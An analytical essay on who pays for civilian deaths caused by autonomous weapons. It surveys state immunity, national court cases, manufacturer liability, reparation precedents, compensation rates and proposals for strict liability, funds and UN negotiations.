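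Italy's Constitutional Court refused in 2014 to give effect to the ICJ's ruling on state immunity. In April 2022, Ukraine's Supreme Court held that Russia could not claim immunity from suits over harm its aggression had caused in Ukraine. The families of the three people who died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could therefore probably win a judgment in Ukraine. Collecting the money would be much harder, because a separate immunity protects most state property abroad from seizure.

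State immunity does not protect a state in its own courts, but national law may still block the claim. English judges use a doctrine called Crown act of state to reject many claims over authorised military operations abroad, and an Israeli statute excludes state liability for harm from acts of war.

### Do the treaties give individuals a right to compensation?

Victims could avoid some of these national rules if international law entitled them to payment. Article 3 of Hague Convention IV and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I impose a wartime duty to pay but do not specify who should receive the money. The scholar Frits Kalshoven argued in 1991 that the 1907 Hague delegates had individuals in mind. The German delegate who proposed the rule had explained it by analogy with private law.

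Most courts have rejected this reading. Neither article gives individuals a procedure for making claims, and governments have usually settled war claims with each other, often for a single sum that the receiving government distributed or kept. This practice suggests that victims had no separate claims, since governments could settle without asking them. It does not prove that no right exists, because governments have long traded away their citizens' interests in other fields. The ICJ left the question open in 2012.

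The leading German case arose from an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 4 September 2009. Taliban fighters had seized two fuel tankers, which got stuck in a river. Georg Klein, a German colonel, feared an attack on his base and ordered American jets to bomb the tankers after an informant said that only insurgents were there. Villagers had come to collect fuel, and the bombs killed roughly 100 people, many of them civilians. Germany gave the victims' families $5,000 each without admitting liability.

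In October 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims from relatives of the dead. It held that international law gave them no individual claim against Germany, and that the German statute on officials' negligence did not cover military operations abroad. It added that Klein had breached no duty in any case, because he had used the intelligence available to him and could not have recognised that civilians were present. The Constitutional Court let the result stand in 2020 but questioned whether the statute excludes all military operations abroad. A future claimant with better evidence of negligence might therefore still have a chance.

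Abdul Hanan, whose two sons died in the strike, went to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the judges found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. The case concerned only the investigation, so they did not decide whether the bombing was lawful or whether Germany owed compensation.

### Chora and Hawija in the Dutch courts

Dutch law has been more useful to victims. Dutch courts can treat a breach of humanitarian law as a wrong under ordinary civil law, so claimants do not have to show that a treaty gives them a personal right.

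During the battle of Chora in Afghanistan in 2007, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound and killed civilians. The government said that the Taliban had been firing from it. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague found that the military logs from the hours before the bombing did not support this claim (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). It held the bombing unlawful because the state had not shown what information would have led a reasonable commander to treat the compound as a military target. According to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*, the government decided not to appeal and agreed to pay damages.

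The Chora ruling could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons. The families did not have to prove what the Dutch commander was thinking, because the state had to explain why it chose the target and could not. A state whose drone left no usable record of why it attacked a house might lose for the same reason. The victims' families would still have to show whose drone it was.

The case over Hawija is harder, because Dutch jets hit the Islamic State bomb factory they were aiming at. Eleven victims and relatives sued over the explosion, which damaged more than 430 homes and other buildings, according to *Victims of Hawija airstrike Iraq sue Dutch State*, a statement by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* reports that in an interim judgment of 17 January 2024, the court ordered the state to produce documents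 supporting its claim that it could not have known civilians would be hit.

In the latest public information, a note of 13 July 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) said that the case was still pending and that a ruling could lead to individual damages. The defence minister had apologised in person in Hawija that January, but maintained in a letter from the Dutch government that the strike was lawful. In June his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused voluntary payments to individuals, saying that they would set a precedent and that arbitrary decisions would be hard to avoid (reported in Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026)). Questions in the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) refer to €10 million for the community instead.

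The Dutch government does pay individuals when it has hit the wrong target. In March 2026 it apologised for mistakenly bombing university staff in Mosul and offered to compensate their families, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* (2026). It had already paid the Mosul businessman Basim Razzo after a similar mistake. If the Netherlands applied the same policy to autonomous weapons, it would pay people a drone had misidentified, but not bystanders harmed in an attack on a real bomb factory.

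### Should manufacturers pay?

Suing the manufacturer has some advantages. A private company has no state immunity, and it usually has assets that a court can reach. It also knows more than anyone else about how it trained and tested the software, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to look for flaws.

The main objection to holding the manufacturer liable is that the army decides where and when to use the weapon. If a company warned that its drone could not tell buses from lorries in snow, and the army launched it in a blizzard, the company should not be liable. But if the drone fails in the conditions it was sold for, the army's control over the launch does little to excuse the company. Sharing the cost fairly may be difficult because, as Alito pointed out, some American states can make one wrongdoer pay the whole sum when the other is immune.

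Suppliers might also leave the market, especially small firms that cannot buy insurance. Cessna stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, though demand had also fallen. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider risk and pricing after *Hencely*. The risk of losing suppliers is a reason to cap liability or require insurance, but not to exempt companies altogether.

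Critics add that the public would pay in the end, through higher prices or through contracts in which the government promises to cover the company's losses. The court in *Boyle* relied partly on this argument. The argument is weaker when companies recover the cost through prices, because a company with safer weapons can charge less. Suppose a company sells 2,000 drones that make 20 mistaken attacks, and pays $500,000 in damages for each attack. It would have to add $5,000 to the price of each drone. A rival whose software made half as many mistakes would have to add only $2,500. Taxpayers would fund the compensation either way, but a government promise to cover every loss would remove the safer company's price advantage.

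No law from 2025 or 2026 appears to make manufacturers liable specifically for military AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. A new EU product liability directive does treat software as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

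That directive does not expressly exclude weapons. It could help a Polish homeowner if a faulty drone from a European manufacturer hit the house during an exercise. It would help fewer people in war zones outside the EU, because European courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. Courts would also have to decide when a product designed to kill is defective. That is easier when a drone crashes than when its software directs it to the wrong target.

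## How much compensation would be owed?

International law sets no fixed amount of compensation for a death. A state that unlawfully kills people must compensate for the full loss, but courts have seldom had to value many deaths at once, so most of the known figures come from settlements and military payment scales. For the deaths of 200 people on an airliner, the available rates give totals from under $2 million to more than $90 million in 2025 prices.

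### What full reparation covers

A state that breaks international law must undo the effects as completely as it can. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, set this standard in 1928 in a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, Upper Silesia, that Poland had taken over from its German owners in 1922. Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility adopts the same rule.

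Article 35 puts restitution first, but a fatal strike leaves little to restore, so nearly all the reparation would be compensation. Under Article 36, compensation includes lost profits if the claimant can establish them. For a destroyed airliner, it would cover the value of the aircraft and probably what the airline would have earned from it before finding a replacement.

Tribunals usually value a death by what the survivors lost. In 1923, a German-American claims commission set out a formula for deaths on the *Lusitania*, a liner that a German submarine had sunk. The formula added up the money the dead person would probably have given the family, the value of the care that person would have provided, and a reasonable sum for the relatives' mental suffering.

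Under this method, the compensation for a machine can easily exceed the compensation for the people in it. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ awarded Britain £843,947 in 1949, of which £50,048, or 6%, was for the dead and injured sailors and the rest was for two destroyers.

Under Article 38, the state also owes interest where full reparation requires it, normally from the date it should have paid. At 4% simple interest, a seven-year delay would add $12.6 million to a $45 million debt.

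Reparation between states is not meant to punish, so a state would not owe more because its weapon was recklessly designed or because no human approved the shot. National courts, however, may award punitive damages. In a default judgment, an Ontario judge ordered Iran to pay C$107 million, including C$100 million in punitive damages, to the families of six people killed on flight PS752.

### Losses with more than one cause

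The ICJ's *Armed activities (judgment)* (2022), on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The deaths of an airliner's passengers easily meet this test, but income that hotels lose because tourists stay away afterwards probably does not. The Court awarded Congo nothing for its claim of damage to its economy as a whole.

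Enemy jamming complicates causation because two states have then contributed to one accident. The ICJ explained that a single state may have to pay in full for harm that several caused, but that in other situations a court should divide the compensation among them. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to pay for all the damage although the Court never found that it had laid the mines. If jamming misled an autonomous battery into shooting down an airliner but did not excuse the battery's owner, a court would probably follow that precedent and order the owner to pay in full, because the damage could not be divided between the two causes.

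### When the injured side contributed

Article 39 reduces compensation if the injured state, or a person for whom it claims, contributed to the harm deliberately or through negligence. The International Law Commission had in mind a manifest lack of care for one's own property or rights, so a minor lapse would not count.

A state's failure to close dangerous airspace could reduce the compensation it is owed. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed its eastern airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and flight MH17 was at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all of it. That could reduce a claim by Ukraine, but it should not reduce one by the Netherlands, which did not control the airspace. An airline that ignored clear warnings might receive less for its aircraft, but compensation for its passengers should not be reduced, because they rarely know about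 such warnings.

A state that leaves its own airspace open and then shoots down an airliner in it, as Iran did in 2020, cannot use Article 39 to reduce the compensation it owes, because leaving the airspace open is part of its own fault.

Article 39 takes into account the negligence of the claimant state as well as that of the victims, which can be hard on families. After the *Vincennes* shot down flight 655, the US Navy's inquiry partly blamed Iran for letting the plane fly towards a gunfight. If a court had agreed, it could have reduced what Iran received for passengers who had done nothing wrong.

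### Congo v. Uganda

Tribunals have more trouble when nobody knows how many people died. In 2005 the ICJ found Uganda responsible for invading Congo and for killings and looting by its troops. The two governments could not agree on a sum, so the Court set one in February 2022. It awarded Congo $325 million, about 3% of the more than $11 billion Congo had asked for, according to PBS's *UN court orders Uganda to pay Congo $325 million*. The award consisted of $225 million for damage to persons, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in DRC case*.

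Congo had claimed compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths. It rounded a survey's estimate of 3.9 million deaths above the normal rate up to four million, divided by ten out of caution, and attributed 45% of the result to Uganda. The Court found that such surveys could not link deaths to Uganda's conduct and that the 45% share had "no basis in law or in fact".

One of the Court's own experts used a database of individual incidents that listed 14,663 direct civilian deaths across the country, a total he thought was almost certainly too low. The database recorded only 32 of these deaths in clashes involving Ugandan troops, but it listed 5,769 in Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied. The judges held that Uganda owed reparation for deaths there, regardless of who did the killing, unless it could prove that its failures as an occupier had not caused them. They concluded that Uganda owed reparation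 for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths in all.

The Court then awarded a lump sum within the range the evidence allowed, taking fairness into account, but did not publish an amount per death. The $225 million also covers injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and displacement, so it comes to at most $22,500 per death if 10,000 people died and $15,000 if 15,000 did. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* says the ruling opens new questions about evidence and the role of judges. The lack of a formula is a weakness because neither government can check how the Court got from the number of deaths to the award. But if the Court had insisted on a name and a date for each death, as Uganda wanted, Congo might have received very little.

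The ICJ also declined to value a life more highly because the killing was deliberate. Congo had proposed $34,000 for each deliberate killing and $18,913 for each other death. The court limited this conclusion to the case before it, but the conclusion helps the victims of accidents, whose families lose just as much.

The lump-sum method could suit a faulty fleet of autonomous weapons. If a random check of 200 out of 2,000 drone attacks found two mistakes, the estimated total would be 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 70. A court could award a sum based on a number in that range without identifying every victim. But it would probably choose a low number because the range is so wide, so the victims' government would have good reason to pay for a larger sample.

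### Fixed amounts after the Gulf War

The UN Compensation Commission handled far more claims by not valuing the smallest ones individually. The UN Security Council set it up in 1991 to compensate people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Someone who had suffered a serious injury, or had lost a spouse, child or parent, could claim a fixed $2,500, up to $10,000 per family, with fairly simple evidence. People with better documents could instead claim their actual losses up to $100,000, and larger claims had a separate category. By 2022 the Commission had paid out about $52 billion from a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

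The UN Compensation Commission's rules treated harm from military operations by either side as a direct result of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A Kuwaiti family could claim compensation from Iraq for damage caused by a stray coalition bomb without showing that anyone had made a mistake. Under such a rule, compensation would not depend on whether an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned or misidentified its target.

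Iraqis could not claim under the scheme unless they also had another nationality. In February 1991 American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which US planners had taken for a command centre. Most of the victims' families could not claim compensation from the Commission.

### The claims commission for Ukraine

A similar body for Ukraine has been agreed but not yet set up. Governments adopted the treaty for it in The Hague on 16 December 2025. By 1 October 2026, 40 countries and the EU had signed, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs 25 ratifications, and the ratifying parties must account for at least half the 2025 budget of the Register of Damage, which already collects claims. Ukrinform reported that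 the German parliament approved the treaty in mid-October. Even if the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027.

The *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) covers harm from Russia's wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. It neither mentions nor excludes autonomous weapons. The families of the three people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia appear to qualify, and the families of foreigners killed in Ukraine could too.

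These claimants may not have to prove that a particular strike broke humanitarian law, because the treaty lists Russia's aggression itself among the wrongful acts. If the commission reads the treaty that way, the dispute over who or what chose the propane tanks would not affect the families' claim. This is not certain, because the commission has not yet adopted its rules on evidence and valuation. It is also unclear whether the commission would follow the Gulf War scheme and compensate people in Ukraine mistakenly hit by a Ukrainian air defence missile.

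The treaty also excludes other victims because of where or when they were harmed. It covers harm in Ukraine's territory and waters, and on Ukrainian aircraft and ships, so it would not cover the car that a stray drone damaged in Lithuania or the two men killed in Przewodów, Poland. Flight MH17 came down before the period the treaty covers, though members could amend the treaty to reach back to February 2014.

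The larger problem is paying the awards. Under the treaty, Russia is expected to fund them and no one else is required to. National courts cannot enforce the awards unless their own country's law expressly allows it, and the planned compensation fund does not exist yet. Russia may join the treaty only if it accepts responsibility and agrees to pay the awards or another amount that Ukraine accepts. The Security Council could take Iraq's oil revenue without Iraq's consent, but Russia can veto any such measure against itself.

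### An airliner with 200 people on board

Suppose an autonomous air defence battery destroys an airliner and kills all 200 people on board, half of them wage earners. At the rates the United States paid for Iran Air 655, the families would receive $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the other victims, a total of $45 million in 1996 dollars. The table compares this with other rates and converts the amounts to 2025 dollars using average US consumer prices.

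| Rate | Per death | Total at the time | Total in 2025 dollars | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1996) | $300,000 or $150,000 | $45 million | $92 million | Two governments, settling a lawsuit |
| Siberia Airlines (2003) | $200,000 | $40 million | $70 million | Governments, as an ex gratia payment |
| Montreal Convention threshold (since December 2024) | About $208,000 | $42 million | $42 million | A treaty on airlines' liability |
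| Iran's PS752 offer (2020) | $150,000 | $30 million | $37 million | Iran alone |
| Congo v. Uganda (2022) | At most $22,500 | $4.5 million | $5 million | The ICJ, as part of a lump sum |
| UN Compensation Commission, fixed amount (1991) | At most $10,000 per family | $2 million | $4.7 million | A UN body |
| Kunduz condolence payments (2016) | $6,000 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | The US military |

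The 1999 Montreal Convention governs what airlines owe passengers on international flights. An airline must compensate a family for proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit, even if the airline did nothing wrong. That amount was worth about $208,000 at the end of 2025. The airline must also compensate the family for proven losses above that amount, unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. In 2024 an Ontario judge held that Ukraine International Airlines had not proved this for flight PS752, so the threshold did not limit what the families could recover.

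The threshold is the only airline figure in the table that comes from a binding legal rule, but that rule binds the airline, not the state that shot down the plane. A family that proves a loss smaller than the threshold receives less. The awards in the Congo case and after the Gulf War also have a legal basis. Both are low partly because the claimants could not prove individual losses, or did not have to. An airline has a passenger list, so a court would have little reason to award a lump sum for a shootdown.

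A court would more likely start from each family's loss. If each of the 100 earners would have given their family $20,000 a year for 25 years, and the court discounted future payments by 3% a year, the loss would be about $348,000 per earner, or $35 million in all. At $50,000 a year, the total would be $87 million. Both totals leave out grief, the care the dead would have given, the aircraft and interest, so full reparation could easily exceed every rate in the table if the passengers were well paid. The same method would give the family of someone who contributed $5,000 a year only $87,000 for lost support. Flat rates are further from full reparation, but they avoid paying the most to the richest families.

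### Why the rates differ so much

Income differences explain only a little of the gap between the first and last rows. Economic output per person in Iran in 1996 was perhaps three or four times that of Afghanistan in 2015, but the payment for an Iranian earner was 50 times as large.

Bargaining power can greatly affect how much a state pays, as shown by two bombings that courts blamed on Libyan agents, although these were deliberate attacks rather than accidents. Libya agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, in instalments tied to the lifting of sanctions. It had paid only about $35 million in total for the 170 people killed on a French airliner in 1989. France then threatened to block the lifting of UN sanctions, and in January 2004 Libya agreed to pay $1 million for each victim, although the families' losses had not changed.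 This was still only a tenth of the maximum it had promised for each Lockerbie victim.

Nationality affects compensation mainly because it determines which government, if any, bargains for a family. The setting also matters, because a shootdown quickly becomes an international dispute with a known list of victims, while a family in a war zone may be dealing alone with the army that attacked them.

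A government negotiating after an autonomous shootdown should at least adjust past compensation rates for inflation. In 2025 dollars, the United States' 1996 payments to Iran would be worth about $616,000 for each wage earner and $308,000 for each non-earner. An offer of $300,000 for a wage earner today would therefore be less than half of what the United States paid, after inflation.

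## Would strict liability or a compensation fund do better?

Strict liability would help more victims of autonomous weapons than the present law does, because the victims' governments would no longer have to prove that anyone broke a rule. A compensation fund could pay people who do not know whose weapon hit them. States have accepted strict liability for falling satellites, but the military powers are unlikely to accept it for weapons soon.

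### War torts

The best-known proposal comes from the American law professor Rebecca Crootof. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can claim money. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) defines a war tort as a serious violation of humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility. An attack may be both a war crime and a war tort, but a war tort does not require a guilty individual.

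Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents prompted courts to develop modern tort law. Unlike criminal law, which prohibits certain acts, tort law lets useful but dangerous activities continue and makes somebody pay for the injuries. She also hopes that a separate name would make it easier for governments to accept responsibility. The United States, for example, was willing to pay for Iran Air 655 but not to admit fault while Iran was calling the shootdown a "massacre". That accusation may partly explain the refusal, but so does fear of further claims.

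Crootof would make states strictly liable for harm caused by the autonomous weapons they field. The usual alternative is negligence, under which a claimant must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. She thinks this would be nearly impossible to prove, because the weapon acts on its own between the human decisions and the harm. That is too pessimistic, since test records or a run of similar strikes can reveal carelessness, although the state usually holds the records.

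Her better argument concerns how often armies use the weapons. Under a negligence rule, an army pays only for attacks in which it was careless. Suppose an army launches 2,000 drones and makes 20 mistaken attacks, each causing $500,000 of harm. Twelve of the mistakes come from 200 launches over towns, and the other eight from 1,800 launches elsewhere. If the army took every feasible precaution, it owes nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, each launch over a town costs an average of $30,000 in compensation (12 × $500,000 / 200), compared with about $2,200 for each launch elsewhere. The army then has a financial reason to send fewer drones over towns.

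Crootof would also hold the state liable when its weapons are hacked, which would encourage it to secure them or field fewer of them. The state would have a defence if it proved that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

However, the 2016 proposal covers only violations of humanitarian law, so a reasonable mistake is not a war tort if, as Pacholska thinks, it is not a violation. Crootof says that holding states accountable requires only clarifying existing law. That is right about attribution, but if Pacholska is right, making states pay for reasonable mistakes would require a new rule.

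A second article with the same title, Crootof's *War Torts* (2022), avoids this problem by extending the idea beyond unlawful attacks. It starts from the fact that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians it affects. Her next article, *Implementing War Torts* (2023), proposes a way to compensate civilians harmed in armed conflict generally. Under a scheme that broad, the families of two people killed in a lawful strike on an ammunition depot could claim, and so could people hit by ordinary shells and bombs. Covering ordinary weapons would make the scheme fairer but far more expensive.

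Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, warns that relying on domestic tort law to develop state responsibility can create confusion, and recommends adapting its principles to the context of war. But the book *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that neither legal theory nor doctrine requires barring civilians' claims for war losses. It attributes the bar to policy considerations, which it finds inadequate.

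### The satellite that fell on Canada

The closest working model is the 1972 Space Liability Convention. When a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the claimant need only prove the damage, its cause, and which state launched the object. The launching state can reduce or avoid liability if the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. The convention makes no exception for interference by outsiders, so the launching state would probably have to pay even if hackers had brought its satellite down.

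On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. It did not admit liability, and the settlement did not mention the Convention.

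Strict liability therefore did not secure full payment or an admission, even though the launching state was known and the loss was well documented. It probably did help Canada, since the Soviet Union could not defend itself by arguing that its engineers had been careful. The Convention's procedure is weak. If negotiations fail for a year, either state can insist on a three-member claims commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

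The model also depends on conditions that are missing in war. Governments track satellites, which seldom hurt anyone when they fall, and the victims' country is usually not the launching state's enemy. An army that fields thousands of attack drones can expect to pay often, and nobody may know whose drone caused a particular death. The Convention does not cover the launching state's nationals, so a treaty that copied it would not help people whose own government attacked them in a civil war.

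### Hazardous industries and dangerous animals

In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles on cross-border harm caused by hazardous but lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant. Under the principles, states should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available.

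These principles are not binding, and they fit industry much better than war. An army is part of the state, so the operator and the back-up payer would be the same government. Some treaties that impose strict liability on industry also expressly exclude war. The 1992 convention on oil pollution, for instance, exempts a tanker's owner if the spill resulted from an act of war.

Pacholska draws an analogy with liability for animals, and Crootof mentions dangerous animals as a familiar case of strict liability. The analogy suits a weapon that acts without moment-to-moment instructions, but the law on animals varies. In England, the keeper of a tiger is liable without fault, while the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if the keeper knew of the trait that made it dangerous. German law lets the keepers of working animals escape liability by showing that they took reasonable care. An army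 would presumably argue that its drone was more like a working dog. If a court agreed, the claim would again depend on what the army knew and how careful it had been. The tiger is the better comparison because an autonomous weapon is dangerous by nature, whether or not it has caused harm before.

### Who would pay, and for which accidents?

Unlike the other designs, a standing claims commission is only a body that hears claims, so the treaty creating it would still have to specify whether claimants must prove fault.

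| Design | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Which causes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | The state that broke a rule | Whose act it was, the breach and the loss it caused | Any, but only with a breach and no valid excuse |
| Strict liability | The state that fielded the weapon | Whose autonomous weapon caused the loss | All four, unless the treaty excludes hostile interference |
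| Fund | All states that field such weapons | That an autonomous weapon caused the loss | All four |
| Standing commission | Whoever the treaty makes liable | Whatever the treaty requires | Whichever the treaty includes |

A fund would be most useful when nobody can identify the weapon's owner. The international oil pollution funds, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, can compensate victims even if the tanker responsible is unknown, as long as the oil came from a tanker. A fund for autonomous weapons could similarly compensate a family that has drone fragments but no serial number, though the family would still need evidence that the drone was autonomous.

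A compensation fund financed by a flat levy on drones would make careful states subsidise careless ones. Suppose two states each launch 2,000 drones, and one makes 20 mistaken attacks while the other makes ten. At $500,000 in compensation per attack, the fund needs $15 million. Both states would pay $3,750 per drone, although the first state's drones caused twice as much harm. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to states with worse records, or by recovering its payments from the responsible state once that state is identified.

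Hostile interference needs a special rule. If the fielding state always had to pay, an enemy could jam a drone near its own town and demand compensation. A treaty could bar claims by a government that caused the interference, as the Space Liability Convention does when the claimant state is at fault, and have the fund pay the residents instead. The fund could then try to recover the money from that government.

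Crootof prefers a specialised tribunal, because states might accept it more readily than the ICJ's general jurisdiction. She would appoint independent lawyers, called International Representative Plaintiffs, to sue states on behalf of harmed people. These lawyers could have brought a claim for the two men killed in Przewodów, Poland, where the government had political reasons not to press Ukraine. In her 2023 article, she adds that one-off bodies such as the commission for Ukraine help "specific and politically popular populations" but have limited reach.

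The most useful combination would probably be strict liability for the state that fielded the weapon, a fund for cases where that state is unknown or an enemy interfered, and a standing commission to decide claims under both.

### Objections

Strict liability would not make an unlawful attack lawful or protect anyone from prosecution. Critics might still say that a fixed payment would let armies pay to kill civilians, and some evidence suggests that prices can weaken moral restraint. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents for collecting their children late, roughly twice as many did so. But armies now pay nothing for most mistaken attacks, so a higher price is unlikely to make them less careful.

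Strict liability could also discourage states from using weapons that are safer than the ones they replace. Suppose human pilots misidentify their target in 2% of attacks and autonomous drones do so in 1%. At $500,000 in compensation per mistake, strict liability adds an average of $5,000 to the cost of each autonomous attack. If the rule covers only autonomous weapons, the state owes nothing for pilots' reasonable mistakes, so the more dangerous method looks cheaper. Applying the rule to both would add an average of $10,000 to each piloted attack and reverse the incentive. This is a strong reason to prefer the broader version of war torts that Crootof developed after 2016.

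A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would also give armies a reason to add nominal human approval, because an operator who approved every target without looking could take the whole fleet outside the scheme. A treaty could guard against this by covering any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, even if a person approved the particular strike.

It is uncertain how much the cost would change armies' behaviour. Ten million dollars is a small sum in a major war, and if it comes out of the central government's budget, the commanders who chose where to fly the drones may not notice. Charging the payments to the armed service responsible would help. Victims would receive compensation even if the effect on behaviour were small.

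Human Rights Watch argues that compensation cannot replace retribution, and this also applies to a no-fault scheme, which would not condemn the wrong. The families who refused Iran's money after flight PS752 because they wanted the truth first show how much this can matter. Strict liability could make the truth harder to get, since a state that pays without any inquiry into fault has less reason to explain what happened. A treaty should therefore require the state to publish the cause of the accident as well as pay compensation, and should still allow prosecutions.

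The hardest problem is getting states to consent. Crootof argued in 2016 that states would have an interest in strict liability because, without it, the public would demand that someone answer for a terrible accident and courts would stretch criminal law to find a culprit. This has not happened so far, although Russian drones appear to have killed three people in Zaporizhzhia without human control. She also points to ex gratia payments and NATO's claims rules as signs that states might accept a more formal duty. This evidence is weak, because governments value ex gratia payments for being voluntary and the NATO rules exclude war damage from civilian claims.

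A better precedent is Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 2003 to deal with unexploded shells and bombs left behind after a war. A state that used them but no longer controls the territory must help with clearance "where feasible", whether or not it used them lawfully. The United States, Russia and China have all joined. The duty is vague and gives victims no right to money, but the protocol shows that major powers can accept some responsibility for the effects of lawful weapons.

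### The UN negotiations

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have paid little attention to compensation. The expert group's 2022 statement on state responsibility (in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*) covers only wrongful acts. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a draft from early 2026 stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. These statements would make it harder for a government to blame the weapon, but they do not help victims when the state has not breached international law.

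The group's 2026 text mostly concerns how armies may build and use the weapons. In August the ICRC praised the draft for banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and for its rules on human control and testing. It requested additions, including a ban on targeting people, but none on compensation. The draft also required the weapons' operation to be traceable and explainable, which could help claimants obtain evidence.

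Reparation was not prominent in the final discussions either. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of a session held the day before the group adopted its report. In it, the chair explains a revised draft and 15 delegations respond, but none of them mentions reparation or compensation. The chair had removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. A duty to pay victims would have been much harder to agree on.

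On 21 November 2026 the review conference in Geneva gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished, according to Jurist. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). All 128 parties must agree to any result.

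Supporters of compensation could propose a clause, modelled on Protocol V, under which states would help people accidentally harmed by their autonomous weapons without having to admit a breach. Even a non-binding text could include a request for states to keep records and publish payment rates.

Some observers would rather negotiate outside the consensus process. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both of which provide for assistance to victims. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. If they also stayed out of a strict liability treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the states most likely to have to pay.
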